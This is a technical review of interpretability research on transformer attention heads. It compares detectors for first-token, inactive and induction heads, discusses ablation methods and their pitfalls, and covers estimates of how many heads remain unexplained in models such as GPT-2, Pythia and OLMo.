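The comparison favours the alternatives, because the 12.2% average uses whichever of 11 functions did best on each model, while the first-token score is a single measure. The published results limit how large this advantage can be, because they include the figures for layer-adjusted output length in the eight models where it was best and in Qwen2.5-3B. Even if that function had found no removable heads in the other five models, its average would be 8.8%, and it cannot exceed 12.2%. If chosen in advance for all the models, this function would therefore still have found at least nearly twice as many removable heads as first-token attention.

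The size of the gap also depends on which models are included. Four of the 14 are versions of OLMo-2 7B at different stages of fine-tuning, and they account for 58% of the total difference. Without them, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%, so the gap falls from 7.6 percentage points to 4.4 but stays in the same direction.

Results for individual models are erratic. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of head scores, yet the removable share in OLMo-2 7B rose from 8.3% in the base version to 19.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning. The benchmark matters as well:

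| Benchmark | First-token score | Best other function |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 10.0% | 21.4% |

On PIQA, no heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B were removable by the first-token score, but 31.3% were in the fine-tuned version. On MMLU, 8.6% were removable in the base version and 1.0% in the fine-tuned one. These differences suggest that small fluctuations in accuracy can greatly change how many heads appear removable.

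Slightly loosening the tolerance for lost accuracy can also change which heads count as inactive. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed the 12.5% of heads with the highest first-token scores, and MMLU accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B, 1.1 in Qwen3-4B and 1.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. Only the Gemma heads would count as inactive with a tolerance of one point, but all three sets would with a tolerance of two. Differences in tolerance may explain much of the apparent conflict between a study that recommends the first-token score and one that finds it inadequate.

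Meeting either tolerance would not show that the heads are inactive in general. The same removal reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.1% to 31.7%. The model must write out a solution to these problems, so an error at one step can cause errors in later steps. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, which need a single pass through the model.

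The two studies also count different things. *Garbage Attention* removes a fixed set of heads, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues select heads separately for each input. Their 12.2% is the average share of heads that the model can do without on one question, and those heads can differ from question to question.

Output length has a built-in advantage in this test too, because zeroing a small output changes little by definition. The test is reasonable if "inactive" means that a head writes almost nothing. It would be less suitable for finding heads that write a large but constant output, which a fixed vector might be able to replace.

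Fixed cutoffs for first-token attention transfer poorly between datasets. To select 15% of the heads in the fine-tuned OLMo-2 7B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The cutoffs for layer-adjusted output length varied only from 0.435 to 0.473. First-token attention also selected different heads depending on the dataset. On MMLU, it selected mostly heads in later layers, including over 60% of those in layer 23, but on PIQA it selected over half of those in layer 3.

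Text length is a likely cause, because first-token attention tends to fall as the text grows. The MMLU prompts include five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, while the PIQA prompts include no examples. The common cutoff of 0.3 is higher than all three values, so it would select fewer than 15% of this model's heads on any of the datasets.

### Errors and different behaviours

Some disagreements are errors in naming. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the label "induction" for heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token, which most researchers call duplicate-token heads. It reports that classifying heads by the usual induction target instead gives the same result for 86.9% of them. When a type is rare, though, overall agreement can be high even if two detectors select almost entirely different heads. The two definitions disagree on about 143 of 1,088 heads,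 and only 100 heads show the usual induction pattern. A detector that never assigned the induction label would agree with the usual definition on 91% of heads.

Other disagreements come from miscalibrated cutoffs. Reusing a "mul" cutoff of 0.3 with "abs" changes the number of heads counted but not their ranking, so the researcher should adjust the cutoff. A first-token cutoff chosen for short text should also be adjusted for long text, although this would not explain why the selected heads moved to different layers.

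Differences between positions in a text are harder to classify. In the 124-million-parameter model, 78–79% of current-token and previous-token labels held at every position checked, and Xu regards the rest as noise from measuring at a single position. But a head's behaviour could also change between positions, and the check does not distinguish the two explanations. The check covered only 23 heads, all from the 30 that ranked highest on another measure. Of the 14 current-token heads, 11 were stable, so the true rate for similar heads could be anywhere from about 49% to 95%. Xu did not test induction heads this way because their target exists only where a token repeats.

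A disagreement between detectors suggests that they are measuring different behaviours if it is predictable and persists after calibration. The disagreement over heads 5.1 and 5.5 meets this standard, because shortening the match affects one head far more than the other in both random and real text. So does the disagreement over token and concept induction heads, which matter for different tasks. A survey could keep "induction head" as a general term, but it should report separate counts for short matches, long matches and matches in meaning.

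First-token heads and inactive heads also need separate names, because the first term describes where a head attends and the second describes how little it contributes. A survey that uses first-token attention to identify inactive heads will miss those with other attention patterns and include some heads whose removal would hurt the model's performance.

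## Whether labels based on attention patterns survive causal tests

A label such as "induction head" usually rests on where a head attends, but it is easy to read as a statement about what the head does for the model. Three separate claims are involved:

- The pattern: on repeated text, the head attends to the induction target.
- The effect: removing the head makes the model worse at continuing repeated text.
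- The job: the model gets worse because the head was finding the target and copying it.

Ablation tests whether a head has an effect, but showing that it does the job its label describes takes further evidence, such as a drop in performance on repeated text that does not appear on other tasks. Feucht and colleagues found such evidence for token induction heads, since removing them harmed copying far more than translation.

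### Ways to remove a head

Researchers remove heads in three main ways. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text chosen at random.

The choice of ablation method can change the result. Suppose one number in a head's output varies between 9 and 11 depending on the text, with a mean of 10. Zero ablation changes that number by about 10, mean ablation by at most 1 and resample ablation by at most 2. If later layers have adapted to a value near 10, zeroing it can disrupt them even if the small variation carries no useful information. Mean ablation avoids most of that disruption. Resample ablation keeps the output realistic but can add misleading information. For example, if the head copies names, its replacement output could contain a name from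 a different text.

The effect of removing a head also depends on where in the text it is removed. Elhelo and Geva zero a head's output only at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. This would miss a previous-token head that supports induction, because the output that induction relies on comes earlier in the text, at the token the induction head later attends to.

### One head or several

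When several heads do the same work, removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model to read a sentence such as "The secret code is" followed by a code word, and to repeat the code word when asked for it later. In one of the six training runs, four heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code word. Xu zeroed them separately and then together:

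| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other heads | 84.7% |

The losses from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 37 percentage points, but removing all four together causes a loss of 69. A survey that tested heads one at a time would probably dismiss head 3, although it may belong to a group that the task depends on. The experiment also supports the claim about what the heads do. Removing the four heads increased the model's prediction error on ordinary stories only slightly more than removing the four others did, so the large loss was specific to the code word.

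Backup heads cause a similar problem. They contribute little while the main heads are intact and take over when those heads are removed. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified some in GPT-2 small that copy names. When Elhelo and Geva searched the same model's weights, they found 21 name-copying heads besides the three main ones, and six of the 21 were known backup heads. Those six can do what their label describes, even if removing any one of them from the intact model would make little difference.

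### A misplaced hook

To remove a head, researchers use a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the model's calculation at a chosen point. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, $z_k$. The model multiplies each head's numbers by that head's part of the output matrix and adds the results:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} W_O^{(k)} z_k$$

To remove the third head, the hook must set $z_3$ to zero before this multiplication. If it instead zeroes the third block of 64 numbers in the output, it deletes a slice of every head's contribution and leaves most of the third head's contribution in place.

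Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and measured how much it matters. The test was a copying task in which the model reads four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should supply the fourth. Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, once with the correct hook and once with the misplaced one. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Two random lists of five would also share none about 84% of the time, so the misplaced hook was no better than guessing at finding the top heads. The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.001.

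Xu's hook intercepts the calculation at the correct point. But many papers say only that they "zeroed" a head, so a reader would need the code to know what they removed.

### When accuracy has no room to move

GPT-2 small answers 99.5% of Huang's copying problems correctly and none of the arithmetic problems used for comparison, so ablating a head can't lower its accuracy on arithmetic. On the copying problems, a head can matter even if removing it changes no answers. For example, if removing it lowers the probability of the correct word from 60% to 40%, and every other word stays below 40%, the model still answers correctly. Huang therefore measures the log probability of the correct answer, which can fall on both kinds of problem.

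In Xu's induction tests, models with about a billion active parameters have an accuracy of only 1–5% before any ablation, so ablation can lower it only slightly. The low scores are probably due more to the test than to the models, since the much smaller GPT-2 does almost perfectly on Huang's version. Huang's prompt is short and repeats three common words, while Xu's is long and repeats only one token. A test with longer matches, scored by probability, would make a drop in performance easier to measure.

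### Five important heads that are not known induction heads

Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. The five were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, where the first number is the layer. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, a fall of about a third in the word's probability. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers, and none of 1,000 sets of either kind matched the selected five.

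The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, so the effects are real. But with such a stable ranking, removing the top five would have a larger effect than removing random sets, whatever the heads' function. The comparison with arithmetic is better evidence of their function. Removing these heads also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by an average of about 0.273, two-thirds of the drop for copying and only 0.139 less.

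A difference of 0.139 is within the range that random sets of heads produce (p = 0.078). Huang then reran the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274), so there is no good evidence that the five heads are specialised for copying. The test did give a positive result in DistilGPT2, where the top five heads showed a much larger loss on copying than on arithmetic (p = 0.001).

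The five don't include 5.1 or 5.5, the two induction heads that Kissane and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. This is surprising because the prompt repeats three words, which should be a long enough match for both heads. There are at least three possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is redundancy. GPT-2 small has other heads with high induction scores, such as 6.9, so most of the copying may continue when one head is removed. Removing all of them together would test this, but Huang removed heads only one at a time. Backup heads would also keep the copying going after a single removal, and a joint removal would not distinguish the two explanations. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to check whether other heads change their output after the first head is removed.

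Disruption of the early layers could explain why the five selected heads rank so high. Four of them are in the first two layers, and every later layer depends on what those layers write. The loss on arithmetic fits this explanation. But removing other heads from the same layers had small effects, so being in an early layer is not enough. The five may do general processing that both tasks depend on, or they may write a large constant output that later layers rely on. Huang used only zero ablation, which would exaggerate the importance of a constant output. Mean ablation would help to separate these possibilities.

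Most likely, early heads with general roles fill the top of the list, and redundancy or backup heads lower the ranks of heads 5.1 and 5.5. The list alone does not show that either induction label is wrong, because even a head ranked sixth would be missing from it.

### Induction heads in Xu's models

Xu removed six heads one at a time from the 124-million-parameter model, which otherwise gets 16.1% of the induction test right. Xu had chosen the heads because their output varied a lot with the input, and then labelled them by attention pattern. Removing any one of the three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5–10 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for any one of the three previous-token heads.

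This is good evidence for the three induction labels, but it does not show that the other three labels are wrong. A previous-token label does not imply that a head contributes to induction, and Xu did not test these heads on anything else. Induction heads use information from previous-token heads, so some loss would be expected, but redundancy could hide it when only one head is missing.

Removing all six heads reduced accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, to 0.85%, while removing six random heads from the same layers reduced it by 5.5 points, to 10.6%. Xu describes the first drop as about four times the second, but by these figures it is 2.8 times as large.

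In the larger models, Xu's cutoff sweep showed that removing every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50 eliminates nearly all correct answers. Random heads from the same layers provide the comparison, again in correct answers out of 2,000:

| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE | 96 | 0 | 26 |

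The induction heads clearly matter in Pythia 1B, and the OLMo 1B result suggests the same but rests on only 20 answers. In OLMoE, removing random heads was enough to eliminate 70 of the 96 correct answers. Xu attributes this to other heads in the layers concerned that have roles related to induction. Further controls, which drew only from heads with a selectivity below 10, give this some support, as OLMoE kept at least 77 correct answers in all eight random draws.

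A test on ordinary web text provides stronger evidence for OLMoE. Xu measured accuracy at positions where the next token had appeared earlier in the text. Removing the four induction heads reduced this accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

Xu also removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from each model. Accuracy on the induction test fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. This fits the standard account of induction. But the control figures are the same as the controls for the induction heads, even though the two groups of heads differ in size and layers, so Xu appears to have reused them. Many of the previous-token heads are in early layers. Without a matching control, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from damaging those layers.

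### Random removals that improve the result

Matched-random controls should show what happens when a model loses heads with no special role in the task. They can give odd results. For example, removing one randomly drawn set raised Pythia 1B from 4% to 36%. Xu removed parts of that set separately, but none of these smaller removals produced a comparable rise.

Bajaj and colleagues saw similar improvements in larger models. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Each prompt was a list of 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. They measured the probability that each model gave to the word that had followed it in the list. Removing 100 random heads raised this probability in seven of the eight models. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally work against this kind of copying.

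*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports a related effect with a different explanation. Removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. A model can predict some tokens from general knowledge or from the earlier text. If a removal damages only the model's use of general knowledge, the earlier text has more left to contribute, so measured in-context learning rises. This could not by itself explain a rise in accuracy like the one in Pythia 1B.

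Whatever the cause, a control that improves performance makes the comparison harder to interpret. If removing random heads raises accuracy and removing induction heads lowers it, the gap between the two results is larger than the loss from removing the induction heads. Researchers should therefore report both results alongside the intact model's accuracy.

When Bajaj and colleagues removed heads in order of induction score, the probability of the next word in the list usually fell. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models:

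| Heads removed | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30% | 0.42% | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 2.44% | 0.13% | 0.19% | 0.06% |
| 40 | 3.32% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 1.42% | 0.02% | 0.16% | 0.06% |

Llama shows almost no change, but it already had very little tendency to continue the list, so this is another floor effect. On a separate task that required models to repeat lists of 14 letters, removing high-scoring heads did more harm than removing random ones in both Llama and Qwen. In Mistral, removing the heads ranked 21st to 40th partly reversed the earlier fall, so a downward trend for the group does not show that each head in it supports copying.

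### Induction heads and learning from examples

The same heads can pass a causal test on one task and fail it on another. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studies few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, given ten words and their opposites, the model should supply the opposite of an eleventh.

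They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about what the task is. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They therefore based the function-vector label on an intervention and the induction label on an attention pattern.

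Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related, since in most models the average function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads.

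They then removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, mainly by mean ablation, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did more harm still. To separate the two types, they removed induction heads again but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

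Earlier studies, including *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, concluded that induction heads are important for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that much of this effect came from heads with both properties. In the seven models with no overlap, such heads must rank below the top 2% by induction score, so a strict cutoff might not label them as induction heads.

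The results differed for token-loss difference, which measures how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. These findings show that a head can fit the induction label and still contribute little to few-shot learning, an ability that researchers often associate with induction heads. They do not contradict the label itself, which concerns repeated text.

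### Heads that attend to the right place

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu asks whether heads that attend to the relevant words for a task help with it. Xu tested three models on completing a sentence with the right name, giving a year later than a starting year, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu selected the five heads that best matched an expected attention pattern (the name task had two patterns) and replaced their outputs with averages.

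The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the change for random heads from the same layers in brackets. The figures in brackets are averages of ten draws, except in the last row.

| What the heads attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| The repeated name | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |
| The starting year | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
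| The current item in the series | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |
| The right city | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (−6) |

Xu normally counts a group as a cause if removing it lowers accuracy by at least 10 points and by at least three times as much as removing random heads does. Five of the 15 groups meet this standard. The others include groups with no clear effect and one that interferes with the task, since removing it raised accuracy by 37 points.

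Some of the effects barely show up in accuracy. When Xu removed the OLMoE heads that attend to the repeated name, accuracy hardly changed, but the right name's lead over the repeated name in the model's scores fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Removing the year heads in OLMo 1B also reduced the model's margin without changing many answers. If we count these two groups and the OLMoE year heads, whose removal slightly lowered accuracy, the total rises to eight out of 15.

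The 81-point loss in OLMo 1B is weak evidence because all five heads are in the first layer, where removing any five heads causes an average loss of 58 points. Xu recommends relying on other tests for groups concentrated in that layer.

For the city task, Xu also removed each of the 15 selected heads one at a time. In Pythia 1B, removing any one of the five selected heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five have first-token attention as their highest score, and Xu suggests that they were adding a signal that competed with the correct answer. When Xu excluded first-token heads and chose the next five candidates, removing them as a group lowered accuracy by 16 points.

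The same rule fails in OLMo 1B, where all five selected heads are first-token heads. Removed individually, three of them lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points, one raised it by 13 points, and one had almost no effect. The five best candidates that were not first-token heads made no real difference to the task. A first-token label is therefore a poor reason to assume that a head has no other role, as L11H14 in Pythia 410M also showed.

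Xu recommends testing heads singly to separate those that help from those that interfere, and says that a group's effect is roughly the sum of the individual effects. The figures fit this rule poorly. In OLMo 1B, the five individual effects add up to a loss of 20 points, but the group's loss was 27. In Pythia 1B, they add up to a gain of at least 65 points, but the group's gain was 37. Single and group removals measure different effects, so neither can replace the other.

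### Labels based on what heads write

Elhelo and Geva tested the labels from MAPS, which come from a head's weights instead of its attention pattern. For a relation such as country to capital, they ranked heads by relation score and removed them from the top down. They stopped when accuracy reached zero, when no heads with a score above zero remained, or at a limit of 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B). Some of their results were:

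| Model and relation | Heads above cutoff | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 9 | 150 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, copying | 2 | 150 | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, noun to pronoun | 8 | 35 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL, country to capital | 60 | 38 | 88% | 0% | 86% |

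These tests show that the ranking is informative, but they do not test the 15% cutoff. Only two heads in Llama-3.1 8B qualify as copying heads, and Elhelo and Geva removed 148 others along with them. The last row is the only exception among 52 combinations of model and relation, because accuracy reached zero before they had removed all the labelled heads.

In 40 of the 52 combinations, removing the ranked heads lowered accuracy by at least 10 percentage points more than removing random heads did. This happened in 29 of 30 combinations for GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models, but in only 11 of 22 for the two Llama models. The 10-point threshold is arbitrary, and at 5 points the Llama figure rises to 16 of 22. Removing the noun-to-pronoun heads had no noticeable effect in either Llama model. Other heads or the multi-layer perceptrons may perform the same function in those models, or the high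 relation scores may not reflect how the models handle the task.

Elhelo and Geva also checked whether the removals harmed other tasks. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads left accuracy on other relations unchanged at about 90%, which is strong evidence that these heads do what their label describes. The evidence is weaker for heads that turn adjectives into comparatives, such as "big" into "bigger". Removing them reduced accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but also on other tasks from 92% to 63%.

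### What failure rate can be given

None of these studies tests every labelled head in a model, so none provides a failure rate for a whole survey. The available rates cover a few types of head and depend heavily on the test.

All three induction heads in Xu's 124-million-parameter model passed when removed one at a time. With only three heads, the true pass rate for similar heads could be anywhere from about 29% to 100%, and weaker induction heads might do worse. Of 15 heads selected because they attend to the right city, only three contributed noticeably to the task, a failure rate of 80%. That rate should not be applied to induction heads, because the city heads came from a top-five list for a more complex task and many of them mainly attend to the first token.

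No comparable rate exists for previous-token heads, because Xu's tests measured their effect on induction rather than on a task of their own. The same is true of current-token, duplicate-token and local heads. The first-token label does not predict any particular loss, so it is unclear what would count as failing a test. Studies of inactive heads test a different claim, that the model can do without them.

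Tests that select heads by rank cannot fill this gap. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, zeroes the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest copying scores and compares the result with removing heads at random. This method selects heads even in layers where no head copies strongly, and it gives one result for the whole group.

Removing every head in turn is feasible, at least in small models. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Michel and colleagues did this for BERT's 144 heads in 2019 and found that most contributed little. Huang has already saved data on how removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects the copying task. Comparing those effects with the same heads' induction scores would give a first estimate of how often removing a head labeled as an induction head makes copying worse. This estimate would still count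 redundant heads as failures of the label, so heads would also need to be removed in groups.

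## How many heads remain unexplained, and why

Causal tests apply to heads that already have a label. Many heads have no label, and published estimates of their share range from under 10% to almost 80%. The surveys behind these estimates count different heads, look for different behaviours and require different amounts of evidence.

### GPT-4o's descriptions of 2,224 heads

Elhelo and Geva tried to describe every head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B without a fixed list of functions. They again used MAPS, their method for reading what a head writes from its weights, and took three steps for each head:

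1. Find the 30 tokens on which the head acts most strongly. The measure is $\lVert e_t W_{VO} \rVert / \lVert e_t \rVert$, the length of a token's embedding after multiplication by the head's value-output matrix, divided by its length before.
2. List the five tokens that the head promotes most for each of the 30.
3. Ask GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to describe any pattern in the lists or to answer that there is none.

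GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps a unit of time to a longer one, promoting "months" for "week" and "year" for "month". A head in GPT-2 XL links science fiction terms, such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber". GPT-4o described a pattern for 60–96% of the heads in each of the middle and upper layers, compared with 20–60% in the early and last layers.

Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the remaining cases (about 17.4% of the checked heads), it described a pattern that the students could not see. In the other 13% (about 2.6% of the checked heads), it missed a pattern that they could see. If the same rates hold for all 2,224 heads, people can see a pattern in about 47% of them (62 − 17.4 + 2.6).

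By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o described a pattern for about a third of the heads in which people saw none. This method might therefore report substantial coverage even for a model with random weights. Elhelo and Geva used random matrices to check their fixed list of relations, and the same control would be useful for GPT-4o's descriptions.

The counting rule may have lowered the figure slightly. GPT-4o was asked to answer just "Unclear" when it found no clear pattern, but it sometimes explained this in a longer response. The rule therefore counted any response containing the letters "clear" as finding no pattern, which would also exclude a response that described a "clear pattern".

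Even an accurate description is based on only 30 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, doesn't specify when the head attends to them, and leaves out any tokens the head suppresses.

### Coverage in other surveys

The table compares published coverage figures. Where a study reports only its leftover share, the table subtracts that share from 100%.

| Survey and model | What it counts | What it looks for | Rule for a label | Coverage |
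|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* | Attention maps from 144 heads | Four visual patterns | Image classifier | 39–68% |
| Pande and colleagues, BERT | 144 heads in each of four versions | Four roles | Attention ratio significantly above 3 | 91% |
| Elhelo and Geva, GPT-2 XL | 1,200 heads | Fixed list of word relations | Correct for 15% of word pairs | 21% |
| Elhelo and Geva, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B | 2,224 heads | Any pattern in what the head writes | GPT-4o describes one | 62% |
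| Xu, 124-million-parameter model | 30 top-ranked heads of 144 | Six attention targets | 30 times baseline | 93% |
| Xu, Pythia 410M | 80 top-ranked heads of 384 | Six attention targets | 30 times baseline | 81% |
| Xu, OLMo 1B | 256 heads | Six attention targets | 30 times baseline | At least 78%, from first-token heads alone |
| Wang and colleagues, two-layer model | 16 heads | Patterns in the tokens a head helps predict | Leftover heads get the last label | 100% |

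In GPT-2 XL, the fixed list covers 21% of heads, while the open-ended method covers 62% of the heads in that model and Pythia 6.9B combined. Both methods use the same weight matrices, so most of the difference probably comes from allowing GPT-4o to name any pattern it finds. These figures therefore do not show which model researchers understand best.

The denominators also differ. Xu classified 28 of the 30 heads whose output varied most with the input. Dividing 28 by all 144 heads gives 19%, one of the figures behind Xu's 17–19% claim, but this counts the 114 heads outside the top 30 as if they had failed the test.

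The two BERT surveys leave very different shares unclassified, even though they have several tasks in common. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* put 61% of attention maps in its leftover class. Pande and colleagues left only 9% of heads without a role, on average, across four tasks that included QQP. Their rule assigns roles more readily, especially the delimiter role. The earlier study used an image classifier, which had to recognise stripes or blocks in a picture of the attention weights. It classified the map for each input separately, so one head could fall into different classes on different inputs.

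*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* called its leftover class "heterogeneous" and considered it the most promising. The other four classes covered attention to neighbouring tokens, to special markers, to both, or within a single sentence. Maps with none of these patterns were the most likely to reflect grammar or meaning, so the paper treated the leftover share, 32–61% depending on the task, as an upper limit on the heads that might do so. Low coverage in that study could therefore mean that more heads reflected grammar or meaning.

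The share of unexplained heads can change with how the attention maps are processed. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) applied the same five classes to raw maps and to "normed" maps, which reduce the attention given to special tokens. The normed maps had more diagonal patterns and fewer block patterns. The paper suggests that the classifier moved the former block patterns into the heterogeneous class.

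Methods also give different results for where the unexplained heads are. GPT-4o found the fewest patterns in the early and last layers. Luger and colleagues looked at which tokens heads attend to in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found middle-layer heads harder to interpret than early ones. Both findings can be correct. MAPS describes what a head writes in terms of the model's vocabulary, and Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers may not yet work in those terms. In the middle layers, a head often responds to information that earlier layers have added to a token, which is hard to see from the token itself.

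### How much of one head a label explains

Coverage treats a head as explained once it has a label, even if the label describes little of its work. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, instead measured how much of one head's effect a description accounts for. Their subject, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, lowers the probability of words that the model is about to repeat. For the text "All's fair in love and", the process is:

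1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

To test this account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these steps. They restricted its output so that reading a token could only lower that token's own score. They also kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For comparison, they replaced the head's entire direct effect on the output with its average. The share explained is

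$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted head}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

On ordinary web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only the attention gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of its effect.

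The remaining 23% corresponds to a change about half the size of the head's full effect ($\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$), because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change for small changes. The restricted head also keeps its real attention weights, so the test shows which parts of the head's activity matter but does not test whether the account can predict how strongly the head will respond. McDougall and colleagues say that they cannot explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be.

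Many surveys would describe head 10.7 badly, despite unusually detailed evidence about it. Xu lists copy suppression among the behaviours that the six standard scores do not test for. On a repeated sequence A B ... A, the model expects B, so head 10.7 should attend to the earlier B and then make B less likely. A detector that checks only attention could therefore label it an induction head. McDougall and colleagues believe that copy suppression explains the "anti-induction" heads that Olsson and colleagues reported.

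A survey could weight each head by its effect. If $E_h$ is the effect of removing head $h$ and $x_h$ is the share of that effect explained by its label, then

$$\text{coverage by effect} = \frac{\sum_h E_h\, x_h}{\sum_h E_h}$$

Suppose a model has ten heads. Nine have labels, an effect of 1 each, and descriptions that explain half of that effect. The tenth has no label and an effect of 6. Coverage by head count is 90%, but coverage by effect is 4.5 out of 15, or 30%. The formula is only approximate for real models, where heads can back one another up and their separate effects do not sum exactly to their combined effect. None of the surveys in the table reports coverage by effect.

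### Reasons for a missing label

A head may have no label for several reasons, which call for different tests:

| Possible reason | Test |
|---|---|
| Its score is just below the cutoff | Lower the cutoff, then ablate the head to see whether it contributes to the behaviour |
| The suite has no detector for what it does | Examine the text where the head writes most, build a detector and try it on new text |
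| The test text does not trigger its behaviour | Run the same detector on more varied text |
| It is inactive | Measure the size of its output and ablate it on many tasks |
| It has several roles, each with a low average score | Score each role only at positions where it could apply |
| It shares a behaviour with other heads | Score and ablate the heads as a group |
| Its function is too complex for a short description | Write the best description available and see how well it predicts the head's behaviour on new text |

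In the 124-million-parameter model, two of Xu's 30 top-ranked heads have no label because their highest selectivities are only 11–13 times baseline, or about 4–5% of their attention on a 256-token text. Lowering the cutoff to 10 times baseline would give both heads a label and raise coverage of the top 30 from 93% to 100%. But Xu describes them as diffuse heads with no dominant pattern, so the labels would explain very little about them.

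A whole type of head can also be missing from a survey's results because the best candidates fall just below the cutoff. In Llama-3.1 8B, Elhelo and Geva found no heads that translate English words into French. The best head scored 0.12 on a set of 32 word pairs, or about four correct translations, and five would have been enough for a label.

Many heads in GPT-2 XL probably remain unexplained because there was no detector for their pattern. Coverage rose substantially when GPT-4o could name any pattern, and this explanation is still likely after allowing for descriptions that people could not confirm. Open-ended methods also have gaps. MAPS, for example, can describe only links between one token and another.

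A detector can test for the right function and still miss a head, because whether the head performs that function can depend on the prompt. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small scores 0.88 for copying names when judged by its weights. When Elhelo and Geva measured its output on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, it scored only 0.23, but it scored 0.92 on a prompt that first showed two other names copied.

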